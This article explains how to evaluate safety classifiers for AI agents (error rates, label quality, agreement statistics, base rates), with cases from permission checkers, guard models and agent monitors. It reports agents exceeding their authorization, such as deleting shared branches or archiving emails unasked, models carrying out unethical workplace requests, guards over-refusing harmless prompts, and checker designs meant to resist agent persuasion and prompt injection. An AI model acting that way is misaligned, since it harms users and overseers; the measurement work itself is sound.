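# Evaluating safety-critical classifiers: metrics, calibration and the gap to deployment performance

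## What a safety classifier decides, and the four possible outcomes

A safety classifier is a program that labels an action, a message or a whole session as safe or unsafe. Other software then uses the label to decide whether to deliver the message or run the command. Spam filters work the same way, and the same statistics can be used to judge safety classifiers. Recently, these programs have begun to make more decisions with no person watching. Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, can stop and ask its user before most commands, but according to the documentation from its maker, Anthropic, current versions by default start interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions instead. Anyone who evaluates a safety classifier needs to know how often it labels unsafe things as safe and how often it labels safe things as unsafe, because the two errors have very different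 consequences.

### Text, commands and cameras

A guard model is a language model trained to label text. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reads a user's prompt and the response that another model is writing. After every token (a word or a piece of one), it outputs the probability that the response so far is unsafe. Guards can be too cautious. In a comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard called WildGuard correctly labeled only 77% of a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", and raised false alarms on the other 23%.

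A permission checker judges an AI agent's actions, allowing or blocking commands in place of a human approver. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes describes the checker behind auto mode, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to allow a command. It also does not receive the output of earlier commands, so instructions planted in a web page do not reach it directly. Many actions skip the checker, including file searches and ordinary edits inside the project folder.

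The third kind is a monitor that predicts whether a machine will stay safe. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, built monitors for a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical "donkey car", all of which steer by camera. From the most recent frames, the monitor estimates the chance that the machine will still be safe a set number of frames later. "Safe" means that the racing car is on the track, the pole is within six degrees of its target angle, or the donkey car is in the right-hand lane. These are physical conditions, so anyone can check afterwards whether the prediction came true, whereas few questions about an agent's commands have such clear answers.

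These categories overlap somewhat. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts prediction inside a checker for agents that operate a computer. Its motivating case is an agent that changes the system's Python version to get a project running. The command looks like a harmless upgrade but later breaks other services that depended on the old version.

The kind of classifier matters when reading a score, because a classifier that does well at one task may not do well at another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model for harmful text, caught 85% of the violations in a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of safe cases. On AgentDojo, a test that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, it caught only 54%, with a similar rate of wrongful blocks (10%).

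### From a command to a consequence

Hughes gives an example from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted exactly that, or may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

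The checker takes the user's request and the delete command as input and outputs a score from 0 (certainly safe) to 1 (certainly unsafe). Someone has to choose a threshold, and the software blocks any command that scores at or above it. Suppose the delete command scores 0.72. The software blocks it if the threshold is 0.5 and lets it run if the threshold is 0.8.

If the software blocks the command, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A user who did want the branches deleted can say so, but Anthropic's rules require the approval to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. If the software allows the command, the command deletes the branches from the server, including one that a colleague was working on and only later finds missing.

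Published systems differ a good deal in how they turn a model's output into a decision. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which screens prompts in Bangla, refuses at an unsafe score of 0.43 or more, sends uncertain cases to review and allows the rest. The approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) returns "allow" or "block" directly, with a confidence and a short reason. *HaloGuard 2.0* scores every token, so it needs a rule for combining the scores. It flags a response if one token scores very high, or if two in a row pass a lower threshold. A rule that required a long run of high scores would miss a harmful answer of a few words. An evaluator therefore always tests the model and the decision rule together.

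The input matters at least as much. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to delete stale experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else, and the checker approved. When the researchers added to the request that only the user's own files could be deleted, the checker blocked the same command. The test's answer key classed the deletion as unauthorized in both cases.

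### Counting the four outcomes

Whether the branch deletion was really unauthorized is one question, and whether the software blocked it is another. Two answers to each make four outcomes. Blocking an unauthorized deletion is a catch, and allowing it is a miss. Blocking a deletion that the user wanted is a false block, and allowing it is correct. A table of how often each outcome occurred is called a confusion matrix. Here is one with invented counts for 1,000 actions:

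| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsafe | 40 (caught) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Really safe | 38 (false blocks) | 912 (correctly allowed) | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The basic rates all come from these numbers:

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | share of unsafe cases allowed | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| Recall | share of unsafe cases caught | 40 / 50 | 80% |
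| False-block rate | share of safe cases blocked | 38 / 950 | 4% |
| Precision | share of blocked cases that are really unsafe | 40 / 78 | 51% |
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are unsafe | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |

Miss rate, recall and false-block rate divide by a true class: take all the unsafe cases, or all the safe ones, and ask what the classifier did with them. Precision divides by a decision: take everything the classifier blocked and ask how much of it deserved blocking. The two views can leave very different impressions of the same classifier. This one blocks only 4% of safe actions, and yet nearly half of its blocks are mistakes, because safe actions are so much more common. (Tables vary in layout. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page, puts the truth in columns and the prediction in rows, so the labels need reading before the numbers.)

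None of these rates means much alone. Yang and colleagues tested the permission checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that it wrongly blocked 12 of 116 authorized actions, about 10%. It also approved 78 of the 84 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, so it stopped only 7% of them. It therefore blocked authorized actions slightly more often than unauthorized ones. Blocking one action in ten at random would have worked about as well, and the researchers found no statistically significant sign that the checker could tell the two groups apart. They deliberately left the limits of the user's permission vague, so these tasks would be hard for any checker. But any classifier's recall must be clearly higher than its false-block rate to show that it can distinguish what it should block from what it should allow.

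Sometimes a classifier returns no verdict, which fits none of the four outcomes, and the evaluator has to know what the surrounding software does then. Yang and colleagues re-sent the requests recorded from Claude Code's checker to a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The larger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second, more careful stage of checking, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Misses on the same 24 unauthorized actions fell from 10 to 1, but because of these default blocks, the drop doesn't show that the larger model is a better checker. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

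Other systems have a third decision. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) uses execute, ask and block. Its combined penalty score counts an unsafe action as a failure of protection only if the action is executed, and counts any question about a safe action as an unnecessary intervention. This is a reasonable way to reduce three decisions to two, but treating "ask" as "allow" would give different error rates from the same data.

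### When "positive" means safe

Most papers use general statistical terms instead of "miss" and "false block". They label one class positive and the other negative, and sort results into true and false positives and negatives. Google's page defines the positive class as "the class you are testing for", which for a spam filter is spam. By analogy, the positive class for a safety classifier should be unsafe, so a false positive is a false block and a false negative is a miss.

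Some papers reverse this convention and treat safe as the positive class. Mao and colleagues code safe as 1 and unsafe as 0, so their false positive is an unsafe situation that the monitor predicted to be safe, and their "false positive rate" is a miss rate. For one racing-car monitor, it rose from 0.42% on normal images to 52.78% on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar images, the monitor therefore passed more than half of the unsafe situations as safe, but a reader used to the usual convention would think it had flagged more than half of the safe situations as unsafe. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025), which studies models that judge how safe a street looks, also counts a correctly recognized safe image as a true positive.

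The choice changes the headline numbers too. Here are the invented counts from above, scored both ways. F1 is a common summary score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| | Unsafe is positive | Safe is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4% | 20% |
| Precision | 51% | 99% |
| Recall | 80% | 96% |
| F1 | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy (share of all labels that are right) | 95.2% | 95.2% |

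The classifier has not changed at all, and its F1 has gone from mediocre to excellent.

Readers can find out which convention a paper uses by first searching for the word "positive". *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) states that the unsafe class is positive. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes risk the positive class and, more helpfully, also describes all four outcomes in words. If a paper has no such sentence, its formulas can show the convention. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines the false positive rate as the share of safe content that a guard labeled unsafe, so it is a false-block rate. If the labels use 1 for safe, that also indicates that safe is the positive class.

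When a paper gives only percentages and class sizes, arithmetic can sometimes show which class an error rate was calculated over. In a test with 50 unsafe and 950 safe cases, a false positive rate of 4.2% cannot be a share of the unsafe cases, because two errors would make 4% and three would make 6%. It fits 40 errors among the 950 safe cases. Self-explanatory names can spare readers this work. Yang and colleagues use "miss rate" and "false-block rate", and *Beyond Plausible Prediction* uses "False-Safe Execution Rate".

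### Test scores and real use

A benchmark is a fixed set of labeled cases on which anyone can run a classifier and count its errors. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents ASSEBench, a benchmark of 2,293 records of AI agents at work that human experts labeled safe or unsafe. ASSEBench measures how well automated judges reproduce those labels.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases that developers used to build or test a classifier and the cases it classifies later. It caused the jump in the racing-car monitor's miss rate. The unfamiliar images came from a model that forecasts future frames, and they had distortions that the monitor's training images lacked.

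A test score is only an estimate of a classifier's performance in use, because the test contains a sample of possible cases and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, therefore distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second figure still covers only cases that resemble the benchmark, while a classifier in use has to handle whatever its users, and sometimes its attackers, send it.

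## Fixing the labels: what counts as unsafe and who decides

All of the error rates above compare a classifier's decisions with reference labels, which are meant to give the right decision for each case. If a label is wrong, a classifier that decides the case correctly is counted as wrong. The evaluator therefore has to settle the labels before computing any error rates, and those choices can change which classifier scores higher. Luo and colleagues labeled the borderline records among ASSEBench's 1,476 safety cases twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 87% against the strict labels and 75% against the lenient ones, while GPT-4.1's rose from 79% to 87%.

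### Harmful text and unauthorized actions

"Unsafe" means different things for a guard model and a permission checker. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that harm in text is a property of the text, so a piece of disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. The harm from an action depends on the authority the action uses and the authority the user granted, both of which lie outside the command. An action is unsafe if it uses more authority than the user granted, or if it carries out an instruction that someone planted in a web page or document.

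Suppose the command `rm -r /shared/runs/0412` deletes the results of an experiment that Alex ran. If Alex asks an agent to delete her old runs and it proposes this command, the command is safe. If Bo asks the agent to delete his own old runs and it proposes the same command, the command is unsafe because it would destroy Alex's results. But if Bo manages the storage and asks the agent to delete everyone's old runs, the command is safe. To label the command, a labeller needs to know who owns the files, what the user asked for and whether the user had the authority to ask for it.

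Li and Zhao conclude that no function of a model's output can decide whether an action is safe. This holds for a classifier that reads only the command, but a permission checker that also reads the user's request can decide some cases, because the request contains at least part of what the user allowed. How many it can decide depends on how much the user wrote down.

An action can also exceed the user's permission without doing damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but it also archives and deletes some, all of which turn out to be unimportant. Labellers would mark this unsafe if they were judging permission, but not if they were judging harm. The choice affects many cases. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of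 runs where doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% of runs where it would not.

Classifiers can also confuse how risky an action looks with whether the user has permitted it. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark called AgentBoundary varied the two separately. Models blocked unauthorized actions well but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. A test set in which every risky-looking action is also unauthorized could not reveal this problem.

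### A rule, a person or a model

The most reproducible labels come from a written rule that a program applies, because everyone who runs it gets the same labels. In the permission-checker study by Yang and colleagues, each task comes with a set of targets that the agent may change, such as particular jobs or files. An action is authorized if every target it names is in the set, and out of scope otherwise. But the labels are only as good as the set, and in this study 132 of the 143 out-of-scope labels rested on restrictions that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output.

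Rules also handle unforeseen cases badly. Zhang and colleagues wrote a contract for each task, with the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and a list of actions that would exceed it. The contract misses any overstep that isn't on the list. Simple rules can also count the wrong things. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models plainly unethical workplace requests, along with ordinary tools for tasks such as sending messages and deleting files. A mechanical filter for tool calls that could change something and had real content found 16,822 cases. Some of those calls reported the request to the compliance department instead of carrying it out.

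Human annotators need definitions of the labels, and *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) provides good ones for judging the actions of agents that operate a computer. An action is "allowed" if it is an appropriate next step in the user's task, "unrelated" if it doesn't advance the task but creates no material risk, and "unsafe" if it would cause or enable a consequential side effect that the task does not require. An action that is both unrelated and unsafe counts as unsafe. Annotators labeled 80 actions allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe. If the three labels are reduced to two, the unsafe share is 40% when unrelated actions are grouped with the allowed ones and 75% when they are grouped with the unsafe ones.

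The OSGuard labels also show that the way a test case was built is not a reliable guide to whether it is unsafe. A model proposed 105 actions for tasks that were meant to be unsafe, and annotators found 17 of them merely unrelated. It proposed another 112 for tasks that only had to fit what was on the screen, and annotators found 19 of those unsafe. Labels taken from the model's instructions would have been wrong about one time in six.

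Human annotators also make mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that a single annotator matched the reference labels on average 94.3% of the time on ASSEBench's security records and 95.7% of the time on R-Judge, an older benchmark. Questions of authorization are also difficult because the user knows best what they meant, and annotators usually have to infer it from a sentence or two.

A language model can act as judge when there are too many cases for people to review. Lumen-bench has 194,400 trials, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged the tool calls that passed the mechanical filter. Luo and colleagues write that model judges handle context better than rules do, but apply criteria inconsistently, can pass on biases and are harder to interpret. Their labels also depend on how much of the response they are given. In *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect authorization, a judge sorted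 refusals by whether they cited authorization as the reason. It labeled 37% of one group of 148 refusals ambiguous. The responses had been cut short, and most of the ambiguous labels went away when the judge read them in full.

These methods combine well. For tasks involving files, Zhang and colleagues used a program to compare the files before and after each run, then gave a model judge the program's findings and the record of the run. For actions such as posting to a forum, the judge worked from the recorded events.

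### Agreement beyond chance

If two labellers work on the same cases, the simplest check is how often they agree. That number can flatter them, because two people who label at random will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Bonás and colleagues provide a real table to try it on. One of them, a native speaker of Portuguese, labeled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. Here are those labels against the judge's, reduced to two classes:

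| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Human: not harmful | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Total | 45 | 38 | 83 |

They agree on 38 + 36 = 74 of 83 cases, or 89.2%. To calculate chance agreement, suppose each kept their overall rates but assigned labels at random. Both would choose "harmful" in (40/83) × (45/83) = 26.1% of cases and "not harmful" in (43/83) × (38/83) = 23.7%, for a total of 49.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.892 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.78. With only 83 cases, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.90.

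Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all cases belong to one class, as they do in most safety data. Two annotators working for Zhang and colleagues decided whether to keep or fix each of 35 tasks. One chose to keep 33 and the other all 35, so they agreed on 33 of 35, or 94.3%. Chance agreement, calculated as above, is also 33/35, so kappa is zero. Zhang and colleagues instead reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided classes, and got 0.939. I would not trust either statistic alone here, because the sample contains only two tasks that either annotator wanted to fix.

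### Two label audits

Hu's *Safety-Flag* combined seven existing benchmarks into a single test with two answers, "flag" or "do not flag". The benchmarks used different definitions of unsafe, from toxic statements about a group to immoral everyday actions, so Hu wrote a rule to convert each set of labels. In ToxiGen, people had rated toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu changed ratings of 4 and 5 to "flag" and ratings of 1 and 2 to "do not flag", and dropped every item rated 3. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the cases that would be hardest for a classifier.

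Hu then took 25 items from each of the other six benchmarks, 150 in all, and had two judge models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, label them again without seeing the existing labels. Kappa against the existing labels was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude, and 0.92 between the two judges. On Aegis, whose labels came from an ensemble of models, kappa against the existing labels was only 0.68 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Claude, although it was 0.91 between the judges. With 25 items, that works out at four or five disagreements with the Aegis labels and one between the judges. Either some Aegis labels are wrong under Hu's policy or both judges share a mistake, and a person would have to read those few items to find out which.

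Bonás and colleagues did use a person, and their audit shows why agreement in a sample can mislead. They had drawn the 83 cases from each of the judge's four categories, so rare categories took up far more of the sample than of the full data. To estimate what the human would have found in all 16,822 cases, they weighted each category by its true share:

| Judge's category | Share of all cases | Human found harmful | Contribution |
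|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the request | 86.19% | 21 of 24 | 75.4% |
| Objected, but carried it out | 8.57% | 17 of 21 | 6.9% |
| Used the tool defensively | 4.07% | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 1.17% | 2 of 13 | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 82.5% |

The judge's estimate of the harmful share was 94.8%. Most of the drop comes from three of the 24 cases in the top row, because that row represents 86% of the data. The 95% interval is therefore wide, from 69% to 93%.

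Three model judges from different companies chose the same one of four labels for 91% of a separate sample of 607 responses. Bonás and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't rule out shared errors. Their human check also covers only Portuguese, while one of their main findings is that models misbehave more in some languages than in English. A judge that labeled Hindi responses harmful too readily could produce part of that gap. The mechanical count of tool calls doesn't depend on a judge and supports the same language differences, though it includes the defensive calls.

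### How a few wrong labels can ruin a score

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are unsafe. The labellers recognize all 10, but they also wrongly mark 1% of the 9,990 safe actions, about 100, as unsafe. About 110 actions are now labelled unsafe. A perfect classifier blocks only the 10 that really are unsafe, so its measured recall is 10/110, or about 9%.

The same labelling error would hardly matter in a balanced test. With 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe actions, labelling 1% of the safe ones as unsafe adds 50 wrong labels, and a perfect classifier's measured recall is 5,000/5,050, or 99%. Labels accurate enough for a balanced benchmark can therefore be useless for a sample of real traffic.

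Wrong labels can also inflate a classifier's scores. A classifier that had learned the labellers' mistakes would block all 110 actions labelled unsafe and score 100% on recall and precision, even though 100 of those blocks would be wrong. This can happen when the same model, or a closely related one, is used both to label the test set and to train the classifier.

In this example, fixing the labels takes little work, because someone only has to recheck the 110 actions marked unsafe carefully. If they recheck only the cases where the classifier and the labels disagree, every correction favors the classifier, and any errors the two share remain. Unsafe actions that labellers marked safe are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of others.

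### Correcting a rate when the judge's errors are known

Sometimes the evaluator only needs a total, such as the share of an agent's actions that were unsafe, and can live with not knowing which individual labels are wrong. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It needs the judge's recall and its false positive rate, both estimated on cases that people have labeled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the short derivation. The judge's positives are the real ones it catches plus the negatives it wrongly flags:

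measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Statisticians usually write this with sensitivity, which is recall, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's recall was 87.1% and its false positive rate was 3.2%. A measured rate of 6% becomes (0.06 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032) = 3.3%. A measured rate of 20% stays at 20%, because at that level the false positives and the misses cancel out. Raw rates are too high when what is being counted is rare, as it usually is in safety work.

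The correction is also least reliable when unsafe actions are rare. In the example with 10,000 actions, the measured rate is 1.1%, and correcting it with a false positive rate of exactly 1% recovers the true rate of 0.1%. If the evaluator instead estimates the false positive rate at 0.9%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it falls to zero. Estimating the false positive rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 safe cases with trustworthy labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, where the specificity estimate was based on three labels and three of four corrected rates were negative.

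When a judge flags nothing, its measured rate is zero and can't be corrected, because the formula can only return zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch from a production agent in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. It also warns against mixing units, such as combining a recall measured over defect types with a rate measured over conversation turns.

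The formula also divides by recall minus false positive rate, so it becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell the classes apart. It assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new data as on the human-labeled data. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when positives become more or less common, provided those error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the rates can differ even between two models answering the same questions. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus false positive rate was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident comparison that ranked them in the wrong order. An evaluator who compares two agents should therefore have people label a sample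 from each.

### What to state about the labels

An evaluation should state its rule for "unsafe" clearly enough for an outsider to apply it, including how it handled borderline cases and any third category. It should also identify who or what applied the rule.

It should also list what the labeller saw. Cut-off text changed the labels in *SudoBench*. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

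A report should list what the classifier saw alongside what the labellers saw. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave their annotators the same information the classifier receives: the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action. Errors on such a test are therefore errors of judgment. It is also legitimate for labellers to know more than the classifier, because a user who loses files is harmed regardless of what the classifier could see. But a miss may then mean that the classifier lacked a fact or a rule, which a better model would not fix.

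The evaluation should report agreement separately for each source and class, as a table of counts with the percentage and kappa. In *SudoBench*, two judge models agreed on 95.5% of the refusals that one of them had labeled as citing authorization, but on only 38% of those it had labeled as unrelated.

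## Computing the metrics when unsafe cases are rare

Once the labels are fixed, the evaluator can count the four outcomes and calculate the metrics. Several of the most common metrics depend heavily on the share of cases that are unsafe, which is usually much larger in a benchmark than in real use. As the example below shows, a classifier with 99% precision in a test can be wrong in four out of five of its blocks in real use, even if its error rates on safe and unsafe cases stay the same.

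### One confusion matrix, worked through

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a permission checker that reads an agent's whole plan before any step of it runs. NEXUS applies nine fixed rules, searches the details of each step for things like passwords and sensitive file paths, and calculates a risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision. The counts below treat everything except "allow" as a flag. They come from 128 synthetic test plans:

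| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsafe | 97 | 6 | 103 |
| Really safe | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Total | 98 | 30 | 128 |

Here are the usual metrics, next to those of a rule that flags every plan without reading it:

| Metric | Calculation for NEXUS | NEXUS | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (97 + 24) / 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Precision | 97 / 98 | 99.0% | 80.5% |
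| Recall | 97 / 103 | 94.2% | 100% |
| False-block rate | 1 / 25 | 4.0% | 100% |
| F1 | (2 × 97) / (2 × 97 + 1 + 6) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Matthews coefficient | see below | 0.84 | 0 |

The rule that flags everything is useless, but it gets 80.5% accuracy because 80.5% of the test plans are unsafe. Its F1 is even higher because F1 doesn't count the safe plans that a classifier correctly allows, so a rule that never allows anything loses little.

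The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts. It is the correlation between the true labels and the decisions: 1 if they always match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are always opposite. The formula is:

(caught × correctly allowed − false blocks × misses) / √(flagged × unsafe × safe × allowed)

For NEXUS, the coefficient is (97 × 24 − 1 × 6) / √(98 × 103 × 25 × 30) = 2,322 / 2,751 = 0.84. For the rule that flags everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians count as 0 by convention. Unlike F1, the coefficient stays the same if a paper treats safe as the positive class.

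Hossain and colleagues report a headline F1 of 0.949, but these counts give 0.965. The recall and false-block rate they report elsewhere match the counts, so the error is probably in the headline F1 rather than the counts.

### Precision at a different prevalence

In most deployments, far fewer than 80% of an agent's plans are unsafe. Suppose the figure is 1%, and NEXUS handles 10,000 plans with the same recall and false-block rate as in the test. It catches 94 of the 100 unsafe plans and also flags 396 (4%) of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 94 of its 490 flags are correct, so its precision is 19%.

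The general formula follows the same steps. The correct flags are a share of all plans equal to recall × prevalence. The mistaken flags are a share equal to false-block rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-block rate × (1 − prevalence))

This is Bayes' rule. It converts the probability that the classifier flags an unsafe plan, which a test can measure, into the probability that a flagged plan is unsafe, which is what someone looking at the flag wants to know. Here are the results for NEXUS at several prevalences. The last column shows the accuracy of giving every plan the more common label:

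| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Matthews coefficient | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.5% (the test) | 99% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 50% | 96% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 95.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 19% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 96.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 96.0% | 99.9% |

F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.32 at 1% prevalence, although the classifier is the same. Accuracy rises slightly, because almost all plans are now safe and NEXUS allows 96% of the safe ones. But at 1% prevalence, a program that allowed every plan would have higher accuracy than NEXUS without catching any unsafe plans.

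The formula is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a plan is unsafe by recall divided by the false-block rate, which for NEXUS is 0.942 / 0.04, or about 23.5. At 1% prevalence, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 23.5 to 99 after it, which gives the same 19% precision. For half of the flags to be correct, the multiplier would have to be 99. Catching every unsafe plan would raise precision only from 19% to 20%, while halving the false-block rate would raise it to 32%.

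The false-block rate is also the least certain of these numbers, because it comes from one mistake on 25 safe plans. At 1% prevalence, two mistakes would have given a precision of 11%, and no mistakes would have given 100%. We can learn very little from a test set with few safe cases about precision in a deployment where nearly everything is safe.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) does the same calculation for detectors of prompt injection, which is when an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. One detector has a precision of 89% when injections are 10% of the inputs, 43% when they are 1% and 7% when they are 0.1%. The 89% implies that a flag multiplies the odds that an input is an injection by about 75, and multiplying odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 999 by 75 gives the other two figures.

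### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem well before AI agents existed. An intrusion detection system searches a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds some. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) asked how low such a system's false alarm rate must be for its alarms to be worth reading.

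The argument is based on a hypothetical small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000, belong to an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, reads the alarms.

If the system detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless event in 100,000, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 66%. If it detects 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson considers more realistic, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson groups each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expects that nobody will care by then when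 the alarm goes off. The false alarm rate therefore limits the system's usefulness much more than the detection rate does.

Axelsson had no intrusion-detection experiments showing how many false alarms people will tolerate. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), cites studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

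The two versions also differ on whether detectors could meet the requirement. In 1999, Axelsson doubted that any detector could combine a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with a detection rate of 50–70%. The 2000 version compares the requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, but a few came close to the target. Axelsson did not fully trust the good results. In one large test, detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks while false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless behavior.

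When intrusions are this rare, nearly every record without an alarm is harmless, however bad the detector is. In the NEXUS example at 1% prevalence, 99.9% of the allowed plans are safe, but 99% would be safe even if the checker allowed every plan. A claim that "99% of allowed actions were safe" therefore means little without the prevalence.

### PreAct-Bench and its 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this reasoning to monitors of AI agents. It contains 1,000 step-by-step records of an agent performing ethical and unethical versions of the same tasks. In the unethical versions, each early step looks harmless but prepares for an unethical act, such as rigging a university's admissions. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether such a step is coming.

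The test gives each monitor a miss rate and a false-block rate, and the paper uses them to calculate precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. A monitor that is right about 90% of the unethical records and 90% of the ethical ones would have a precision of only 44%. These are the results for five of the seven models in the main comparison:

| Model | Miss rate | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
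| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 32% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% |

The paper counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical records and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven monitors meets both thresholds. Gemma3-27B misses the fewest unethical records, but about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

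The 8% is the share of user queries found to be malicious in studies of people's conversations with chatbots. According to a footnote, it is only the closest available proxy for the rate at which models misbehave. There is no obvious reason for the two rates to be similar, since one describes users and the other describes agents. If 1% of agents' tasks ended in misbehavior, Gemma3-27B's precision would be about 6%.

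GPT-5.4's precision of 100% also needs careful interpretation, because it reflects the absence of false alarms on the ethical records in the test. By Bayes' rule, a false-block rate of exactly zero gives perfect precision at any prevalence. If the true rate were 1%, precision would be 86% at 8% prevalence and 41% at 1%.

### Curves that cover every threshold

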